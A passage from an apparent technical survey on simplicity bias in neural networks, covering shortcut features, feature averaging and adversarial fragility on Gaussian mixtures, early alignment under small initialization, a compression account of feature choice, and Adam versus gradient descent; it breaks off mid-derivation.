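Retraining the last layer also requires the hidden layer to contain the core feature. With constant λ, the hidden layer may learn that feature after enough training. Under the conditions of LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, the core weights stay close to their tiny initial size, so a new last layer would probably have little core-feature signal to use. Good results on photographs don't show whether ordinary training teaches the hidden layer the core feature, because the networks in those experiments usually start from pretrained weights. Qiu and colleagues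 point out that pretrained networks often represent the core feature well before training on the new task begins, while networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn it at all.

### Upweighting early mistakes

Another approach finds the minority examples from the errors a network makes early in training, when it relies mainly on the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples. Across four image and text tasks, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that uses group labels for every training example.

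LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis suggests when the first network's mistakes should identify the minority group. Once the network relies on the shortcut, the examples it misclassifies are almost exactly that group. Before then, its mistakes reveal little about group membership, so it must train at least until the shortcut dominates. With constant λ, it must also stop before the core feature corrects its mistakes on the minority group. The crossing-time formula suggests that a stronger shortcut leaves more time between these two points.

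Giving minority examples more weight has the same effect as raising λ. Suppose λ = 0.01 and the first network identifies the minority group perfectly. Counting each of those examples 20 times would raise the effective λ to about 0.17 and reduce the idealised crossing time from 59 to 11. Discarding majority examples also raises λ, and LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis predicts that the shortcut will then grow more slowly from the start.

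Using early mistakes to find the minority group fails when the network learns the spurious and core features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found that early mistakes identified the group well in the parity task, where the network learned the spurious feature long before the core one. In a harder staircase task and an image task with a harder spurious feature, the misclassified examples overlapped poorly with the true minority group. The examples in both sets always made up less than half of all the examples in at least one set, and giving the misclassified examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

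Choosing when to stop training the first network is also hard without knowing the groups. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time using a small validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential.

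## What do neurons learn when each class has many clusters?

When a linear feature competes with a nonlinear one, the network either ignores the nonlinear feature or learns it with separate neurons. When each class contains many clusters in unrelated directions, the network can instead use every feature but merge them, so that each hidden neuron points along an average of many features. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Averaging*. The resulting network classifies new examples almost perfectly, but small deliberate changes to the input can fool it.

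### Clusters at right angles

The data are a Gaussian mixture with k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster centre μⱼ lies √d from the origin, and the centres are orthogonal to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, which have similar numbers of clusters. The noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate.

Suppose d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters in each class. The centres are then 100 from the origin and about 141 from one another. The noise moves a typical example about 100 from its centre, but only about 1 in any given direction, because it is spread over 10,000 coordinates. The direction of each centre is a feature, because an example that lies far along it almost certainly comes from that centre's cluster.

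One way to classify these data is to give each cluster its own neuron, with a threshold that keeps the neuron off for all the other clusters:

f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ ReLU(μⱼ·x − d/2),

where yⱼ is the label of cluster j. The averaging network has only two distinct neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(S₊·x) − ReLU(S₋·x).

S₊ is the sum of the cluster centres in class +1, so it points in the same direction as their average. S₋ is the corresponding sum for class −1. Both networks are very accurate on new examples.

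In the XOR mixture, one neuron could not respond to both clusters of a class because their centres pointed in opposite directions. When the centres are at right angles to each other, a neuron pointing along S₊ responds to every cluster in class +1, even though it is about 82 degrees from each centre.

### The cost of averaging

To compare how easily the two networks can be fooled, we can ignore the noise and start with an input exactly at a centre in class +1. In the averaging network, S₊·x equals d and S₋·x equals 0. Now move the input by −t(S₊ − S₋), which is against all the centres of its own class and towards all those of the other class. S₊·x falls by tkd/2 and S₋·x rises by the same amount, so they become equal when t = 1/k. Since S₊ − S₋ has length √(kd), the input has then moved a distance of

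√(kd)/k = √(d/k).

In the example, this distance is 10. The input has moved only 1 unit along each of the 100 centre directions, so its position along its own centre has changed from 100 to 99. But each neuron adds up 50 of these changes, so S₊·x has fallen from 10,000 to 5,000 and S₋·x has risen from 0 to 5,000. Any further movement flips the label.

The network with one neuron per cluster tolerates a movement of at least √d/3, or about 33. Such a movement changes the dot product with any centre by at most d/3. The dot product with the input's own centre therefore stays above 2d/3, and the others stay below d/3. The threshold is d/2, so the same single neuron remains active and the label doesn't change. Li and colleagues prove that this tolerance also holds for nearly all examples with noise included.

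The best possible tolerance is about half the distance between two centres, or 71 in the example. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that no classifier can reliably withstand movements of that length. When the classes have equal numbers of clusters, such movements can cause errors on at least half the examples. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which essentially picks the nearest centre, tolerates movements almost that long.

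An ordinary test set would not reveal the averaging network's weakness, because random noise moves an example by only about 1 in the vulnerable direction and the boundary is 10 away. The weakness grows with the number of clusters. With k = 1,000, a deliberate movement of about 3.2 would cross the boundary.

### From fragile networks to averaged features

Researchers proved that trained networks are fragile on data of this kind before anyone had proved what the neurons learn. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied individual training points at nearly right angles to one another. They relied on a theorem that, for networks of any width, the weights approach a direction satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum margin once gradient flow has classified every training example correctly. Every maximum-margin network satisfies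 these conditions, but some other networks may too. They proved that if there are not too many training points, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the conditions is fragile on such data.

The simplest example has one training point on each of the d coordinate axes, at distance √d from the origin, with half the points in each class. A network with one neuron per point and suitable thresholds still classifies a training point correctly after it moves by up to about √d/2, which is 50 when d = 10,000. Removing the thresholds and halving the incoming weights leaves the output on every training point unchanged, so the new network has a larger margin relative to its weights. But each training point now lies on the edge of the region where every other neuron becomes active. Moving a point by 2.8 towards the other class's points slightly activates all of that class's neurons, and together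 they flip the label.

The proof requires fewer training points than dimensions, but the effect also appeared in experiments with many more points than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels. They then moved the points along a single direction, with the sign depending on the class. This flipped the network's predictions for all points near the minimum margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. The points had to move far less than √d, and the results were almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000 neurons.

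*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem from training points to new examples drawn from the clusters. If the cluster centres are close enough to orthogonal, training on a number of examples roughly proportional to k, up to powers of log d, is enough for the network to classify new examples accurately. Yet moving almost any example a distance on the order of √(d/k) along S₊ − S₋ flips its predicted label. This holds for any width and any initial weights, provided training reaches a small loss.

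The data alone do not make this fragility unavoidable. Frei and colleagues point out that when the noise is much smaller, copying the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust. They explain the fragility by comparing the trained network with the linear rule whose weights are proportional to S₊ − S₋. Both are sensitive to movement along all k centres at once, even though the network is nonlinear.

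Frei and colleagues' theorem does not identify the function the network learns. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that training from small initial weights produces the averaging network. When they trained a network of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the neurons that contributed most to the output pointed along two directions, the averages of the two classes. Li and colleagues then proved a version of the conjecture with fixed outer weights.

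### How training produces the average

In Li and colleagues' network, half of the outer weights are positive and half are negative. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains each neuron's incoming weights and bias term. In their proof, Li and colleagues write the incoming weights as the sum of their initial values, a multiple of each cluster centre and a multiple of each training example's noise. They then track how the coefficients of the cluster centres grow.

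A neuron with a positive outer weight starts in a random direction. Since the noise is about as long as the cluster centres, some examples from almost every cluster activate the neuron. Training adds a small multiple of the cluster centre to the neuron's weights for each active example from class +1, and subtracts one for each active example from class −1. The initial weights are so small that a single step outweighs them. Li and colleagues prove that, after the first step, every training example in class +1 activates the neuron, while the multiples of the class −1 centres in its weights stay close to zero.

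All the clusters in class +1 now push the neuron at the same time. Each adds its own centre at a rate that depends on how many training examples it has and how much influence they have on the gradient. The clusters have nearly equal numbers of examples. Their influence also stays nearly equal, because examples that the network classifies less confidently produce larger gradients and catch up. The neuron's incoming weights therefore approach

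w ≈ λ S₊/d,

where λ grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. Every neuron with a positive outer weight follows the same path, so a wider network just has more copies of the same neuron. Neurons with negative outer weights approach a multiple of S₋ in the same way.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The dimension d must be at least on the order of k¹⁰ and the number of training examples at least on the order of k⁷. The learning rate must shrink at least as fast as 1/d², and the variance of the initial weights must be smaller than the learning rate by a factor of about k⁵. For 100 clusters, k¹⁰ is 10²⁰, so the example with d = 10,000 is far outside the theorem's range. Li and colleagues say weaker requirements may be enough.

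Their experiments show averaging in much lower dimensions. They trained ten neurons on 1,000 examples from ten clusters, with d = 3,072 and initial weights of about 0.00001. After 100 steps, each neuron was almost equally aligned with all five centres of its class. Increasing the training set to 50,000 examples didn't prevent this, and neither did making some centres more than twice as long as others. Li and colleagues conclude from further runs that averaging requires a small learning rate and small initial weights.

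They also tried centres that were not quite at right angles, but the largest cosine between two centres was only 0.009. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value, so we can learn little from this experiment about clusters that clearly resemble one another.

Using larger initial weights to avoid averaging would not necessarily make the network robust. Frei and colleagues' theorem applies to any initial weights, so a network that starts with larger ones still becomes fragile if it trains for long enough.

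### Labels for individual clusters

Class labels don't require the network to distinguish the clusters within a class. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict which of the k clusters each example came from. To predict the class, they added the probabilities of the clusters in class +1 and subtracted those of the clusters in class −1. Under similar assumptions, they prove that each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre and that the network tolerates movements proportional to √d.

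The proof guarantees a tolerance of √d/10, which is 10 in the example with 100 clusters. This is no better than the averaging network's tolerance, so the guarantee is an advantage only with more than 100 clusters. The constant 1/10 is probably smaller than necessary, because a network whose neurons matched the centres exactly would come close to choosing the nearest centre.

Training with cluster labels does not rule out a fragile solution either. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the neuron for each cluster points along that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. The network identifies the clusters almost perfectly and has a loss close to zero, but a perturbation of the input on the order of √(d/k) still flips the predicted class. The robustness gained from cluster labels therefore depends on gradient descent reaching the solution with separate features.

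*Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek, 2025) studies a regression problem with k relevant directions. In simulations with nearly orthogonal directions, networks with somewhat more neurons than necessary learned all of them. This can change when the directions are more similar, because above a certain dot product between them, a solution that averages all the directions turns from a saddle point, which training can leave, into a minimum. So orthogonal features do not always lead to averaging, and the outcome also depends on what the network has to predict.

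Li and colleagues looked for averaging in image features by merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five. They replaced the last layer of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 neurons. With two labels, the neurons for each group were about equally aligned with the average features of each of its five classes, while with the original ten labels, each set of neurons aligned mainly with one class. A 1,000-neuron network trained on image features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, showed the same pattern. In both cases, the earlier training had already arranged the images into clusters.

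They also trained 18-layer networks from scratch, on the same two CIFAR-10 groups and on odd versus even digits in MNIST. As the allowed change to the image grew, networks trained with ten labels stayed more accurate on the two-class task than those trained with two. This supports the remedy, but finer labels could improve robustness for other reasons, and the experiment did not measure whether the hidden neurons averaged features.

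Adversarial training is an alternative that needs no extra labels. On the synthetic clusters, it worked best with adversarial changes to the inputs of length 40, close to the theoretical limit of 39 for noiseless data. It partly separated the features, but less than training with cluster labels did, and the network was slightly less robust.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal's remedy keeps the class labels and changes the neurons. In their 2024 paper, Min and Vidal replace ReLU(w·x) with

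[ReLU(w·x)]^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. They call this a polynomial ReLU. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length one, the new output is the old one multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that are far from its own direction. In the example with 50 clusters per class, a neuron pointing along the class average has a cosine of 0.14 with each centre, so with p = 3 its response is only 2% of what it would be with an ordinary ReLU.

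The change also affects which way neurons turn early in training. Suppose a neuron with a positive outer weight has a cosine of 0.2 with one centre in class +1 and 0.1 with another. With an ordinary ReLU, both centres pull on it equally. With p = 3, the pull is proportional to the square of the cosine, so the nearer centre pulls four times as hard. As the neuron turns towards that centre, the difference increases.

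Min and Vidal (2025) prove that for p > 2, gradient flow can find a network with nearly the best possible robustness. The proof assumes small noise, squared error and small initial weights. It also requires every centre to have at least one neuron that starts clearly closer to it than to the other centres of the same class. Random initial weights in high dimensions do not meet this requirement, but networks that started from random weights still became robust in experiments.

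In further experiments with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a trained two-layer ReLU network was fragile, as were a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier. The polynomial ReLU network with p = 3 was nearly optimal.

The 2024 paper reports how accurately networks with 500 hidden neurons identified MNIST digits under several kinds of deliberate change.

| Allowed change to the image | ReLU | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
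|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Up to 0.05 in every pixel | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Up to 0.1 in every pixel | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Total length up to 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Total length up to 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The gains are large, and ordinary accuracy barely falls. However, the gains are weak evidence that averaging caused the original fragility, because each digit already had its own label. In a separate experiment on telling odd digits from even ones, where each class contains several digits, higher values of p again made the network more robust, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal suggest that the new activation helped because the hidden layer's outputs varied in more directions.

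Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) later build directly on the cluster structure. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, they try to derive robustness guarantees from the approximate clusters that pretrained networks form.

### Is averaging a form of simplicity bias?

Li and colleagues describe feature averaging as a form of simplicity bias because the averaging network is almost linear. Whenever at least one of its two neurons is active, the predicted label is the sign of (S₊ − S₋)·x, so a single linear boundary determines nearly all of the network's decisions.

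Averaging also fits Morwani and colleagues' definition of low-dimensional simplicity bias. The averaging network's output depends only on the directions S₊ and S₋, although the rest of the input is enough to classify accurately. With two clusters per class, removing these directions moves the centres of class +1 to (μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and (μ₂ − μ₁)/2, and those of class −1 to (μ₃ − μ₄)/2 and (μ₄ − μ₃)/2. The remaining input is an XOR mixture, which a two-layer network can learn.

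This is also extreme simplicity bias if S₊ − S₋ counts as a single linear feature, because the network relies on it almost exclusively. But if each cluster centre counts as a separate feature, the network uses all of them equally and so does not show this bias. Treating the centres as separate features is more useful for explaining the fragility, which arises because small changes along many centres add up.

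Under either description, averaging is not rich feature learning, because the hidden layer does not keep the features separate. All 50 clusters in a class produce nearly the same hidden outputs, so retraining the last layer could not separate the clusters.

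## How do small initial weights and the amount of data affect which features are learned?

Feature averaging depends on small initial weights because they let the data determine where the neurons point before the network's output has much influence on training. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, and each neuron turns towards one of a few directions independently of the other neurons. Researchers call this stage early alignment, and it also occurs with many other kinds of data.

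### One neuron on its own

With the logistic loss, neurons affect one another's training only through f(x). While f(x) is close to zero, every example has an influence of about ½ on the gradient. Under gradient flow, a neuron with incoming weights w and outer weight a then follows

dw/dt = a D(w) and da/dt = w·D(w),

where D(w) is half the average of y x over the examples, counting those that leave the neuron off as zero. Neither equation involves any other neuron. The function that governs early alignment is

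G(w) = w·D(w) = ½ × average of y ReLU(w·x).

It is positive when the neuron's output tends to be higher on class +1 than on class −1, and negative when the reverse is true. (Shi and colleagues use the letter G for a vector, the average push on a neuron. Here it is a single number.)

D(w) is also the gradient of G. Its component perpendicular to w turns the neuron, and its component along w changes the neuron's length. If the incoming and outer weights start out equal in size, gradient flow keeps them equal. A neuron with a positive outer weight then turns uphill on G, and one with a negative outer weight turns downhill, at a speed that does not depend on the neuron's length. The length grows exponentially, at a rate equal to G at the neuron's current direction if the outer weight is positive, and −G if it is negative.

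For the four XOR points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), G(w) = (|w₁| − |w₂|)/8. Among unit vectors, G is highest at (±1, 0), where it equals 0.125, and lowest at (0, ±1), where it equals −0.125. These four directions solve the problem. A neuron that starts along (0.6, 0.8) with a positive outer weight shrinks slightly at first, because G is −0.025 there, but it reaches (1, 0) after about 6 units of time. Growing 1,000-fold from there at a rate of 0.125 takes about 55 units, and growing a million-fold takes about 110. Smaller initial weights therefore give neurons more time to turn before the output is large enough to matter.

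*Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, gives a two-dimensional example in which the neurons pointed in only three directions after 3,000 steps. The approximation fails once the outputs grow. According to the survey, later training is hard to predict in general, and the extension to deeper networks is still an open problem.

### A target with one direction

G is simplest when the target is linear. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies a regression task with Gaussian inputs, squared error and targets y = β θ·x, where θ is a unit vector. The inputs x and −x are equally likely and have the same y x. A neuron is active on exactly one of the two, so D(w) is the same positive multiple of θ whichever way the neuron points. G then has one peak, at θ, and one trough, at −θ.

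Each neuron's component along θ grows, while the rest of its weights stay near their tiny initial size. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that SGD with one example per step brings every neuron in a network of any width close to θ or −θ, if the initial weights are small enough and no neuron starts pointing too far in the wrong direction. They also prove that the neurons stay aligned while the network grows to fit the target.

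A network can reach a low loss without this arrangement. Four neurons pointing along (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), with outer weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, compute 1.2x₁, although none points along the first coordinate. If the target is 1.2x₁, the loss is zero, so SGD would stay at this solution if it started there. From small initial weights, SGD instead ends up near the aligned solution.

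In one run with 1,000 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, it took 3,540 steps for every neuron to come within 3 degrees of its final direction and 6,440 steps for the loss to fall below one millionth. The initial weights still determined how much each neuron contributed. In 20-dimensional runs with 4, 16 and 64 neurons, the shares predicted from the initial weights had a correlation of at least 0.948 with the final shares, on a logarithmic scale. The cases of larger initial weights and more complicated targets remain open.

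### Why a few directions dominate

On general data, G can have many peaks and troughs. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that only those where |G| is largest matter as the initial weights shrink towards zero. They assume gradient flow on the logistic loss, a slightly smoothed ReLU and an odd input dimension, but the result holds for almost any data.

The proof uses the differences in growth rate. Suppose |G| is 0.12 at one peak and 0.10 at another, and the neurons at both start out equally small. When the faster neuron has grown 10,000-fold, the slower one has grown about 2,150-fold. Because both of its layers lag behind, it contributes about 22 times less to the output. If the initial weights are a million times smaller and the faster neuron grows to the same final size, the slower one contributes about 2,150 times less. So besides letting neurons turn, small initial weights amplify a modest difference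 between features into a large one.

Tsoy and Konstantinov call the neurons at the largest values of |G| prominent. The number of directions these neurons occupy depends on the data, not the network's width, although a wider network is more likely to have at least one neuron in each direction. If the data points also stay away from the edge of a prominent neuron's active region, these neurons keep their directions until the weights grow to an ordinary size. Until then, a network with thousands of neurons behaves like one with a single neuron per direction.

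For data with an XOR pattern, the theorem gives the features exactly, provided the four clusters are tight and symmetric, with centres at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) in the first two coordinates. |G| is then largest at the four cluster centres. As in Ben Arous and colleagues' analysis, 20 neurons are almost always enough to find all four.

The neurons do not always point at the clusters. In one simulation, the line through one class's clusters was at 60 degrees instead of 90 to the line through the other's, and almost all of the 4,096 neurons turned to directions at right angles to the clusters of the opposite class. Calculating G for this arrangement gives the same four directions. A neuron pointing in one of these directions responds less to its own class than it would if it pointed at a cluster, but it does not respond to the other class at all.

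### What happens later in training

For the XOR-like data, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that neurons left small and badly aligned after early alignment do not catch up later. If training continues forever from small enough initial weights, the four directions' share of the weights approaches 100%.

This result assumes that in a network with four neurons, one per cluster, the neurons approach the four centres and become equal in size. The evidence for this assumption is good but incomplete. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that such a network reaches perfect accuracy when the clusters are very tight, and that the assumed end point has a larger margin than any nearby solution. In simulations where the four neurons started with sizes from 0.0001 down to 0.0000001, their sizes were almost identical by the end.

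They describe this late stage as extreme simplicity bias. The network loses the variety of directions that its random initial weights provided, which could matter if the hidden layer is later used for a different task. It keeps all four directions that XOR needs, so it is not ignoring a useful feature in favour of a simpler one.

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this possibility on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which the digit always matched the class of the photograph during training. They trained an 18-layer network from initial weights 32 times smaller than usual. At various points in training, they retrained the last layer to measure decoded accuracy on the photographs.

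Decoded accuracy rose quickly at the start, so even training that favoured the digits produced better features for photographs than random weights did. It peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for networks trained on photographs alone. It fell by 8.1 ± 0.8 points between epochs 64 and 256 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so features from the middle of training were better for this transfer task than those from the end.

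The photograph features were still in the hidden layer, but they had become very weak compared with the digit features. The drop in accuracy occurred when the retrained layer had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the retrained weights were about 50 times larger. The original training also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights and may have contributed to the weakening.

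The experiment gives less support to the idea that small initial weights cause the drop. Accuracy still fell by 6.4 ± 2.4 points with ordinary initial weights, so that drop may be as large as the one with small weights. The match between digits and photographs had a clearer effect. The late drop vanished when 5% of the training digits could fail to match their photographs, although the network still relied mainly on the digits.

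### More examples, fewer directions

G depends on the training examples, so with a small sample it can have peaks that arise by chance. Boursier and Flammarion prove in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2025) that the error in D(w) from using n examples instead of unlimited data shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d log n / n), for all neuron directions at once. With enough examples, neurons can settle only near the directions that unlimited data would give.

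There may be far more directions when there are fewer examples than dimensions. If the inputs are all at right angles to one another, the number of directions is on the order of 2ⁿ for n examples, or about a million for 20 examples. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) finds that, in this case, each neuron aligns with the average of y x over a subset of the examples, which can differ from neuron to neuron.

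Boursier and Flammarion then follow training to the end for one regression task. The target values are

y = β*·x + noise,

and the network minimises the squared error by gradient flow from small initial weights. If n is larger than a constant times d³ log d, the network is very likely to converge to

f(x) = ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x).

Here β₊ is the ordinary least-squares solution, the linear rule with the smallest squared error, for the half of the data where β*·x is positive, and β₋ is the solution for the other half. With this much data the two are nearly equal, so f(x) is nearly linear. The result holds at every width unless all the outer weights start with the same sign, which has a small chance of happening in a narrow network.

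Early alignment prevents the network from reaching the global minimum of the training loss, even when it is wide enough to fit every training example exactly, noise included. Every neuron with a positive outer weight becomes active on exactly the examples where β*·x is positive, and every other neuron becomes active on exactly the rest. The network is therefore linear within each half of the data and can fit that half no better than least squares does. Fitting the noise would require neurons that are active on only some of the examples in a half, and no such neurons remain after alignment.

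The proof assumes that the inputs are symmetric around the origin, are spread almost equally in all directions, and keep a minimum distance from the boundary where β*·x = 0. It also assumes that each neuron's outer weight starts at least twice as large as its incoming weights. Boursier and Flammarion dropped the minimum distance and the weight condition in their experiments. They trained 10,000 neurons by SGD on five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, with a noise variance of 0.09.

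Networks trained on small samples fitted the noise and did much worse than least squares on new data. With about 3,000 or more examples, the networks no longer fitted all the noise, and their test error came close to the noise level. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the neurons pointed within about 26 degrees of the least-squares direction or its opposite. A few unaligned neurons still fitted some individual examples, so the results did not match the theorem perfectly.

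In ten dimensions, the networks stopped fitting every example at around 10,000 examples but came close to least squares only at around 80,000. The larger number suggests a dependence on dimension even steeper than d³. A large learning rate does not seem to explain why the networks failed to fit the noise. When Boursier and Flammarion kept training a network on 8,000 examples while reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.00000001, the training loss barely changed. They found similar behaviour with a smooth activation function, and also when they trained that version with Adam.

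Theory predicts that a network in the lazy regime, where neurons keep their random directions, would fit the noise no matter how many examples it was trained on. For this task, small initial weights and plenty of data together lead the network to learn a rule that is both simple and correct.

### Paying for a more complex rule

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, with networks learning more complex features when they have more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as data compression. Suppose someone has the inputs and we want to send them the labels in as few bits as possible. We could first send a prediction rule, then the information needed to correct its predictions. A complex rule takes more bits to send but may need fewer corrections.

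For N examples, the best rule p is the one that minimises

L(p) + N × E(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. E(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictions. The first cost is fixed, while the second grows with the data, so a complex but accurate rule eventually becomes worth its price.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit determined the label and its colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. Encoding the labels from colour alone takes about 0.81 more bits per example than encoding them from the digit. If the digit rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, it would give the shorter total description after about 1,230 examples. A network that behaves like the best compressor should switch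 from colour, the spurious feature, to the digit, the core feature, at that point.

The other experiment added a complex spurious feature. The digit gave the correct label only 85% of the time. The images came from two equally common sources with opposite links between colour and label, so colour alone was useless for predicting the label. But each image also had a watermark, a pattern of pixels at its edge, that revealed its source. Colour and watermark together determined the label exactly, but to use them the network had to learn 100 different watermarks. The compression account predicts that networks will use the digit when there is little data and switch to colour and watermark as the data grow, so more data would make them less reliable on images from a new source.

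The description length L(p) is hard to measure directly. Marty and colleagues estimated it by training networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature was informative. They then added up how much worse each network predicted the next examples than the final network did. A rule therefore has a short description if a network can learn it from few examples. This makes the theory depend on neural networks more than it may seem to, but it still has to predict which feature a network relies on when several are present.

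The theory accurately predicted the sample size at which networks switched features, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed values across many versions of the two tasks. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and the experimenters shuffled one feature at a time to see which one each network relied on most. Making the current feature noisier reduced the number of samples needed for the switch, while adding more watermarks increased it. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only rules that use separate features, but the networks switched gradually.

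Training time is one alternative explanation. With a fixed batch size, a larger dataset gives more updates per pass, and LaBonte and Muthukumar show that a core feature may need many updates to overtake a shortcut. Marty and colleagues stopped training when further training brought little improvement, so the networks with more data may also have trained for longer.

### The best predictor in each setting

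The two findings are compatible, because the best predictor is simple in one setting and complex in the other.

| Task | With few examples | With many examples | Best predictor for data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy linear target | fits the noise | nearly linear rule | linear rule |
| Noisy target from five ReLU neurons | fits the noise | close to the target | the five-neuron function |
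| Digit, with colour right 75% of the time | colour | digit | digit |
| Digit right 85% of the time, with watermarks | digit | colour and watermark | colour and watermark |

In all four cases, more data brings the network closer to the best predictor. The five-neuron target is the most useful comparison because Boursier and Flammarion changed only the target in their experiment. The network again stopped fitting the noise, but this time it approached a nonlinear function. This took about 17,000 examples, compared with about 3,000 for the linear target.

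The compression account is also consistent with the linear case. A rule that fits the noise must store information about each example, so its description grows with the number of examples, while a linear rule in five dimensions always has five coefficients. Marty and colleagues likewise report that memorising can give the shortest description when there are very few examples.

It also explains why more data does not help when a simple feature predicts every training label, as in the original MNIST-CIFAR task. The simple rule then has no extra loss on each example, so adding examples never favors a more complex one.

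Shah and colleagues' experiment with noiseless 7-slabs is harder to judge. The linear feature gave no information about the labels of 10% of the examples, so encoding the labels of 40,000 examples with it would take about 4,000 extra bits. Under the compression account, networks should keep using the linear feature only if a slab rule takes at least 4,000 bits more to describe than a linear one. That is possible if slabs take many thousands of examples to learn, but Marty and colleagues did not test slabs. With 50 coordinates, d³ log d is about 490,000, so the dataset may also have been too small for the kind of change that Boursier and Flammarion describe.

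Unlimited data would not remove the early preference for a shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data with λ = 0.1, G calculated from the whole distribution is 0.20 along the shortcut and about 0.18 along an XOR direction. Very small initial weights would magnify that difference, although the best predictor uses XOR. Their simulated networks could still learn XOR later. No theorem yet establishes when a network will recover from early alignment and when it will stay stuck, as it does on the noisy linear target.

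The compression account predicts which rule the network should learn but does not explain how gradient descent finds it. Its experiments also used initial weights of ordinary size, a variant of Adam and early stopping, so early alignment may not have caused the switches. Boursier and Flammarion explain the mechanism, but only for regression with a linear target.

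## Does Adam learn richer features than gradient descent?

Most of the proofs so far cover gradient descent or gradient flow, but most people who train large networks use Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that the optimizer affects which features a network learns. On a mixture of three Gaussian clusters, they prove that gradient descent learns one linear feature, while a simplified version of Adam learns two features and a nonlinear decision boundary.

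### The Adam update

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam corrects both averages for starting at zero, then changes the weight by −ηm/√(v + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. A weight whose gradient stays near 0.001 moves about as fast as one whose gradient stays near 1, because dividing by √v removes the difference in scale.

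If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, then m = g and √v = |g|, so Adam becomes signGD, which changes each weight by −η times the sign of its gradient. Every weight moves the same distance at every step, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. Adam's first step is always a signGD step. Most of the theorems use signGD in place of Adam because its update uses only the current gradient.

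### Three clusters and a bent boundary

In the mixture of Vasudeva and colleagues, class +1 has two equally common clusters centred at (μ₁, μ) and (μ₁, −μ), and class −1 has one cluster centred at (−μ₃, 0). The classes are equally common. Two numbers, μ and ω, determine the positions:

μ₁ = (μ/2)(ω − 1/ω) and μ₃ = (μ/2)(ω + 1/ω).

With μ = 0.3 and ω = 2, the positive clusters are at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative one is at (−0.375, 0). All three centres are 0.375 from the origin, so the optimal boundary passes through it.

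The design adapts the slab data of Shah and colleagues. The first coordinate is a linear feature, and the second resembles a 3-slab. Unlike in the slab theorem, neither coordinate predicts the label perfectly, and a rule that uses both is more accurate than a rule that uses one.

If the noise has standard deviation σ in both coordinates, the Bayes-optimal boundary is

x₁ = −(σ²/(ωμ)) log cosh(μx₂/σ²).

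Away from the horizontal axis, this boundary is close to the two straight lines x₁ = −|x₂|/ω, so the optimal region for class −1 is a wedge that opens to the left. With σ = 0.1, the boundary at a height of 0.3 is at x₁ = −0.138, so the optimal rule puts the point (−0.1, 0.3) in class +1, while a linear rule that uses only the sign of x₁ puts it in class −1. The linear rule is wrong 0.62% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for the optimal rule.

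### One neuron under each optimizer

The theorems use the linear loss −y f(x). Under this loss, the push on a neuron with outer weight +1 is the average of yx over all examples, counting those that leave the neuron off as zero. For Gaussian clusters, Vasudeva and colleagues calculate it exactly:

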